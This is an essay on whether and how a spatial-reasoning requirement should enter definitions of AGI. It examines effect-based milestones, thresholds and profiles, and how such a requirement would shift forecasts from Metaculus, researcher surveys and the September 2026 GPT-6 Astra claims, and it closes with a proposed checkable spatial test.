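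Gary Marcus, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, disagrees with Chen and colleagues. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, he and his co-authors argue that performance on individual tasks isn't enough to show general intelligence, and that Chen and colleagues have changed the historical meaning of AGI. The dispute is partly about words, but spatial reasoning shows that it is also about what a system can do. Someone could agree with Chen and colleagues about every olympiad result and still ask whether the same system can tell which way a person in a photograph has turned.

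### Milestones defined by effects

A milestone can also be defined by what AI does to the world rather than by a list of abilities. *A Definition of AGI* describes several such milestones that could arrive before or after AGI as the paper defines it. "Recursive AI" can do all AI research and development by itself and produce much more advanced systems. "Replacement AI" does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, which makes human labour economically obsolete.

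Recursive AI and Replacement AI differ greatly in how much spatial reasoning they need. AI research consists mostly of writing code, designing experiments and interpreting results. Some of it involves pictures, such as reading graphs or checking an image model's output, but little of it resembles mental rotation. A system could probably reach Recursive AI with a serious spatial weakness, and might then be able to design a successor without that weakness. Replacement AI covers physical work, so it would have to do the jobs of plumbers, surgeons and architects.

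The best argument for judging a system by its effects is that people want to know about the effects. If a system produces expert-quality work across many paid jobs, insisting on a further test of generality can look like "metaphysics obstructing an obvious practical fact", as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) puts it when setting out the case for performance-based definitions. People can see whether AI has taken over a laboratory's research without settling whether visual processing is part of intelligence.

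One drawback is that effects depend on more than ability. A shortage of computer chips, a new law or a cautious company could delay an effect for years after a system became capable of causing it. An effect is also weak evidence of a system's other skills. A government that knew only that AI had automated AI research couldn't tell whether the same system could safely help plan a hospital. Since people usually work alongside AI, it may also be hard to tell when a system has done the whole job alone.

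### A threshold, a profile or a label

Someone who thinks spatial reasoning should count has three practical options. One is to add a spatial threshold to the definition, such as "and scores above the 25th percentile of adults on each of four kinds of spatial test". This gives a clear verdict, and high scores elsewhere can't hide a failure. Naming the tests in advance also answers an objection that *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises, that people can get the verdict they want from a performance-based definition by choosing a favourable benchmark.

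The usual objection to setting a threshold for a particular ability is that there is no natural place to stop. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) notes that definitions that list abilities help diagnose a system, but that the list is never complete. If spatial reasoning gets a threshold, a musician could argue that rhythm should too. A reasonable answer is to reserve thresholds for abilities that many jobs require and that other scores don't capture. There is a fair case that spatial reasoning meets both conditions, at least in people, and a weaker case that rhythm does.

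A named threshold also gives developers a reason to train for the tests. This can raise scores without producing the ability being tested, as with the box-counting models that learned to give the right total but could not count the layers. Private test items and several kinds of problem would help, but the person judging the milestone would then have to trust whoever holds the items.

Another option is to publish a profile without a verdict. Burnell and colleagues, Fourati and *A Definition of AGI* all favour reporting more than one number. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that AI's abilities vary so much between tasks that a single metric can't easily capture them. A profile is useful here only if it has a separate entry for spatial reasoning, and grouping abilities can remove that entry. Prunty and colleagues began with 18 capabilities in four families, one of which was understanding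 objects and space. After dropping two capabilities and merging those that tended to occur together in their test items, they had eight, none with "space" or "spatial" in its name.

A profile of a system's capabilities lets people apply their own weights. Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees in six types of work to choose the five capabilities that mattered most for each of their main activities and divide 100 points among those five. The researchers then used the points as weights to combine a system's capability levels, with a geometric mean as the default.

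Suppose a system's spatial level is a tenth of its level on everything else. If spatial ability has 5% of the weight in a job, a weighted geometric mean puts the system's suitability score at 89% of its value without the weakness. If spatial ability has 40% of the weight, the score falls to 40% of that value. An arithmetic mean would give 96% and 64%. The same weakness is therefore a minor problem for one employer and disqualifying for another, and a single verdict on AGI can't reflect that difference.

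These scores only compare systems, as Prunty and colleagues point out, and don't test whether a system is good enough for the job. A system could score high and still always get one essential step wrong. Profiles also don't resolve forecasts, because two people on opposite sides of a bet that AGI will arrive by 2030 could both use the same profile to claim they won.

The remaining option is a label with an exception, such as "expert-level except spatial tasks". The public could learn from it that something important has happened without assuming that the system can do everything. The label would also have suited many 2025 models, which were strong in mathematics and poor at mental rotation.

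One exception could lead to others. Based on *HumanSightBench*, an accurate label might also have to exclude counting, and a long enough list of exceptions would make "expert-level" meaningless. Readers may also assume that an exception for spatial reasoning affects only obviously spatial jobs, and forget that lawsuits can involve site plans and patents can include diagrams. A label would be more informative if it specified how weak the system is, compared with whom, and whether it had tools. "Below the median adult at perspective-taking, without tools, in November 2026" is clumsy, but a user could act on it. It would also need regular updating, because the best score for drawing floor plans has been rising every month.

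## How would a spatial requirement change forecasts of AGI?

A spatial requirement would delay AGI only if spatial ability were among the last abilities that AI systems gained. Several well-known forecasts already imply this requirement, so stating it would change how people check whether AGI has arrived more than when they expect it to arrive. A system with weak spatial reasoning could satisfy a forecast based on a total score, and nobody can say what would satisfy a forecast that doesn't define AGI.

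### Whichever requirement comes last

If a definition of AGI has several requirements, AGI arrives when a single system meets all of them, so adding a spatial requirement delays it only if spatial ability comes last. Suppose that in 2029 AI meets the last of the other requirements, which is to build on what it learned a month earlier. If AI matches people on spatial tests in 2027, AGI arrives in 2029 with or without the spatial requirement. If it doesn't match them until 2031, the requirement adds two years.

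Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has an 80% chance of meeting all the other requirements by the end of 2030 and a 90% chance of meeting the spatial one. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If AI meets the spatial requirement in every case where it meets the others, the chance is 80% and the spatial requirement makes no difference. The lowest possible chance is 70%, if AI meets all the others in every case where it fails the spatial one.

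A forecaster who adds a spatial requirement needs to estimate how likely a system is to reason well about space *given that* it meets all the other requirements. If the chance of meeting those other requirements is 80%, an estimate of 90% gives an overall chance of 72%, and an estimate of 95% gives 76%.

There are reasons to expect that a system meeting the other requirements would also meet a spatial one. Models with better general scores mostly have better spatial scores, and a system that could do AI research could work on its successor's spatial weaknesses. But progress is uneven, and a single system has to meet every requirement. Good floor plans from one company's model and good long-term memory in another's would not add up to AGI.

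A spatial requirement lowers the forecast much more if spatial ability is far behind other abilities. If AI has an 80% chance of meeting all the other requirements and a 30% chance of meeting the spatial one, its chance of meeting both is 24% if the two are independent, and 30% if any AI that meets the spatial requirement also meets the others. Spatial ability could be that far behind if the requirement is set at the level of architects or engineers, since nobody seems to have measured how far models are from that level.

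### A forecast based on a total score

In October 2025, Khoja and Hiscott published Khoja's estimate of when a company would release a model that scores above 95 on the 100-point scale from *A Definition of AGI*. He gave a 50% chance by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

A system that failed every clearly spatial item would score at most 96 out of 100, so it could settle this forecast if it lost almost no points on the other items.

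A separate spatial test would probably not change Khoja's dates much if he is right about what is holding AI back. He expected ordinary engineering to solve visual reasoning and navigation memory, and thought that only continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training, needed a breakthrough. If a system that scored above 95 had a 95% chance of also passing the spatial test, the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 would fall from 50% to 47.5%. Because his estimate rises by 15 percentage points a year between his two forecast dates, the 50% date would move back by about two months. If the chance of passing were only 80%, it would move back by about ten months.

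### Metaculus and the model car

Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from its users, has two questions about AGI. The easier one is about "weakly general" AI. Its conditions include doing well on the mathematics section of the SAT, read from images of the pages, and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. A system needs some spatial ability to read a geometry diagram or find its way between rooms, but it could probably pass while doing badly at mental rotation.

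The harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which Barnett wrote in 2020, still required a model car in March 2026, according to a copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. A single system must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges who are trying to unmask it
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people
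- average at least 90% on a large set of questions from many fields
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark, with one attempt at each

The last condition comes from a copy on the prediction market Manifold, which has the question's older wording.

Building the car is partly a spatial test, because the builder has to work out how to orient each part. It also tests robotic hands, so a failure wouldn't show whether the reasoning or the grip was at fault. A separate spatial requirement would probably push back the forecast for this question only a little, because a system that had built the car would already have shown considerable spatial ability, and robotic hands may well take longer to develop than spatial reasoning.

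The older wording on Manifold also required at least 75% in every subject of the question set. The March 2026 wording keeps only the average, so a system can now make up for a very weak subject with strong ones. Adding a spatial requirement would reverse that change in one area.

According to Manifold's copy, the question can also resolve without a test if the developers confidently and credibly state that their system meets the conditions, or if a majority of the question's author and two AI experts vote that it does.

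The estimate for the harder question moved from October 2033 in October 2025 to September 2032 in March 2026 and 15 April 2030 in late 2026. The estimate for the easier question barely moved, from 15 August 2027 in October 2025 to 3 September 2027 on Metaculus in about summer 2026. The same Metaculus page listed 8 November 2030 for the harder question, just over three years after the date for the easier one. The difference in wording therefore shifted the estimate by about as much as a year of news about AI did.

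### Surveys of researchers and forecasters

Wording made an even bigger difference in the largest survey of AI researchers, from 2023. One question was when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another was when machines could fully automate every occupation. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation soon afterwards. Most of the 69-year gap must therefore come from how people responded to the two questions rather than from their beliefs about AI.

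According to AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, taking the median of the experts' answers also has a high impact on the combined forecast, though AI Impacts has very low confidence that this improves the forecast. A spatial requirement wouldn't change either survey question, because "every task" and "every occupation" already include spatial work. Even if it changed the answers by a year or two, the change would be undetectable.

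*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May 2026, defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. This definition doesn't mention spatial ability, but it is one of the hardest for a spatially weak system to meet. Architects and drafters have mainly non-physical jobs, and the system can fall short on only 10% of the tasks in each occupation, so excellent legal work can't make up for bad building plans.

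The median expert in that survey gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 40% (half of 80%), not 50%. The same calculation gives 60% by 2065, so even odds fall between those dates. The late date may also reflect caution. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress and found that experts had expected too little and superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had expected even less.

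Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give a much earlier forecast, with a 35% to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. They describe it as better than top experts at "virtually all tasks", which might allow an exception for spatial tasks, but their requirement that it can automate all white-collar work would rule that out. They expect an earlier milestone, an AI researcher that makes human researchers unnecessary, during 2027. That system would need little spatial ability.

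### Minimal AGI

DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg uses "minimal AGI" to mean an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%, and expected "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human cognition, three to six years after minimal AGI.

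Most people can say which way a person in a photograph has turned, or how a table would look from the other side. If Legg's definition is taken literally, a system that usually got these wrong would not be a minimal AGI. Morris and colleagues, including Legg, would accept a system's inability to do a typical human task as evidence that it is not an AGI. A spatial requirement would therefore only make explicit what Legg's definition already requires.

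Demis Hassabis of DeepMind expects AGI in two to three years, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. He defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, so it is not entirely clear whether a system that fell short only in spatial reasoning would qualify.

The table shows which forecasts a system that fails spatial tests could settle.

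| Forecast | Date or chance | Could a system that fails spatial tests settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Khoja, score above 95 | 50% by the end of 2028 | Yes |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | 3 September 2027 | Perhaps, depending on how badly it fails |
| Metaculus, general AI | 15 April 2030 | Probably not, because of the model car |
| Legg, minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 | No, if taken literally |
| Lifland and colleagues, top-expert-dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 | Probably not |
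| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2050, if before 2100 | No |
| 2023 survey, every task | 2047 | No |
| 2023 survey, every occupation | 2116 | No |
| State of AI Report | 2027 | Nobody can tell |

The last row is a prediction by the investor Nathan Benaich, whose annual report ends with nine forecasts for the coming year. One of them is "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), points out that it has no definition. Benaich grades his own predictions each year and requires a forecast with several conditions to meet all of them. That rule can't be applied to "AGI 2027", which lists no conditions.

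### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, telling reporters that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" but that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it once did under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

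News coverage was firmer than this. Constantin (2026) was headlined *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. But Brockman himself went further in Thompson (2026), *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, saying he personally thought "we're there". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said that AGI had arrived.

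The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, replied on 10 September with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Their verdict wasn't based on any stated requirements, so adding a spatial one couldn't have changed it.

The Society then compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed. The main figures include 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, and the two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 from the two harnesses. None of these tests measures spatial ability. ARC-AGI-3 comes closest, since its games take place on coloured grids, but ARC Prize itself warns that a near-perfect score on it doesn't prove AGI.

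Some of the proposed tests would require Astra to reason spatially. Psychometric tests would include paper folding and mental rotation. The Coffee Test, associated with Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, which also takes a robot body. The Society acknowledges that Astra hasn't been tested directly on some of the proposed dimensions. The Society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game.

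Another test on the list, by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, has ten tasks. Success on eight counts as strong evidence of generality, so a system could fail a spatial task and still pass.

The critics interviewed in Musser (2026), *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, didn't bring up spatial ability either. Ben Goertzel said that Astra lacked a creative spark, and Joscha Bach said that a truly intelligent system would need far less data and computing power. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, partly because a model can use other software where it is weak. So spatial evidence seems to have played almost no part on either side. Relevant results for Astra exist but are mixed. It beat people at questions about real scenes in *FlowBench* but scored below them at drawing floor plans.

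Any spatial requirement should follow the Society in judging each model only by its own work. Days after the launch, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A stronger, unreleased model had produced the proof, and Astra had formalised and verified it. The Society treats the proof as evidence of what OpenAI can build, but not of what Astra can do. Similarly, one model's spatial score and another's mathematics score don't show that any single system can do both.

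### A requirement that someone could check

To settle a bet, a spatial requirement needs private questions, a stated group of people, a pass mark, rules about tools and time, and a rule about reliability. Here is one possible version for expert-level AGI, with illustrative numbers.

A named AI system meets the spatial requirement on the first date when it passes a test under these rules:

- **Questions.** A body independent of AI developers writes 1,600 new questions, 400 each on mental rotation, spatial visualization, perspective-taking and route-finding. It publishes samples and keeps the rest private. A quarter of the questions in each group use formats that don't appear in the samples, and the body retires every question after one round of testing.
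- **People.** The comparison group is 300 adults with at least five years of paid experience, 100 each from architecture, mechanical engineering and land surveying. They get the same instructions and practice questions as the system.
- **Pass mark.** In each of the four groups of questions, the system's score is no more than five percentage points below the median (50th percentile) of the 300 people.
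- **Tools and time.** The system may reason in writing but may not run code or use other software. People may write notes but may not draw, fold paper or build models. Both get up to five minutes per question.
- **Reliability.** A question counts as solved only if the answer is right in three versions with different wording, picture sizes or viewing angles. The same rule applies to people, who see the versions on three separate days.

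Each person would answer 20 questions from each group in three versions, or 240 in all, which is about 80 a day.

The number of questions and the five-point margin can greatly change a system's chance of passing. Suppose the median expert solves 85% of the questions in every group, and a system is exactly as good. With no margin and 400 questions per group, it would pass each group a little over half the time, but all four only about one time in 12. With the margin, it would pass all four about 76% of the time with 100 questions per group and about 99% of the time with 400. Weak systems are also less likely to pass longer tests. With the margin, a system that could solve only 75% of the rotation questions would pass that group 15% of the time with 100 questions and 1% of the time with 400. These figures assume that the system's errors on different questions are independent.

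The reliability rule lowers any test-taker's score, so it has to apply to people as well as systems. Otherwise, testers would be comparing a system's worst performance with a person's average performance. A pass mark at the 90th percentile, as in Morris and colleagues' Expert level, would require more than 20 questions per person, because luck on such a short test spreads out people's scores and makes the top tenth look better than they are.

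The ban on code is the rule most likely to cause an argument. A forecaster who cares only about finished work would let the system run code and would have to let the engineers use their design software too. The ban makes sense if the test is meant to predict how well the system handles spatial problems that have no ready formula. A system could pass the two versions at different dates, so bettors should choose one beforehand.

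The professionals might score about the same as other educated adults on the rotation questions, where Stieff's chemists had no advantage over novices. If AGI is defined at the level of ordinary people, a representative sample of adults could replace the professionals, with no other change to the rules.
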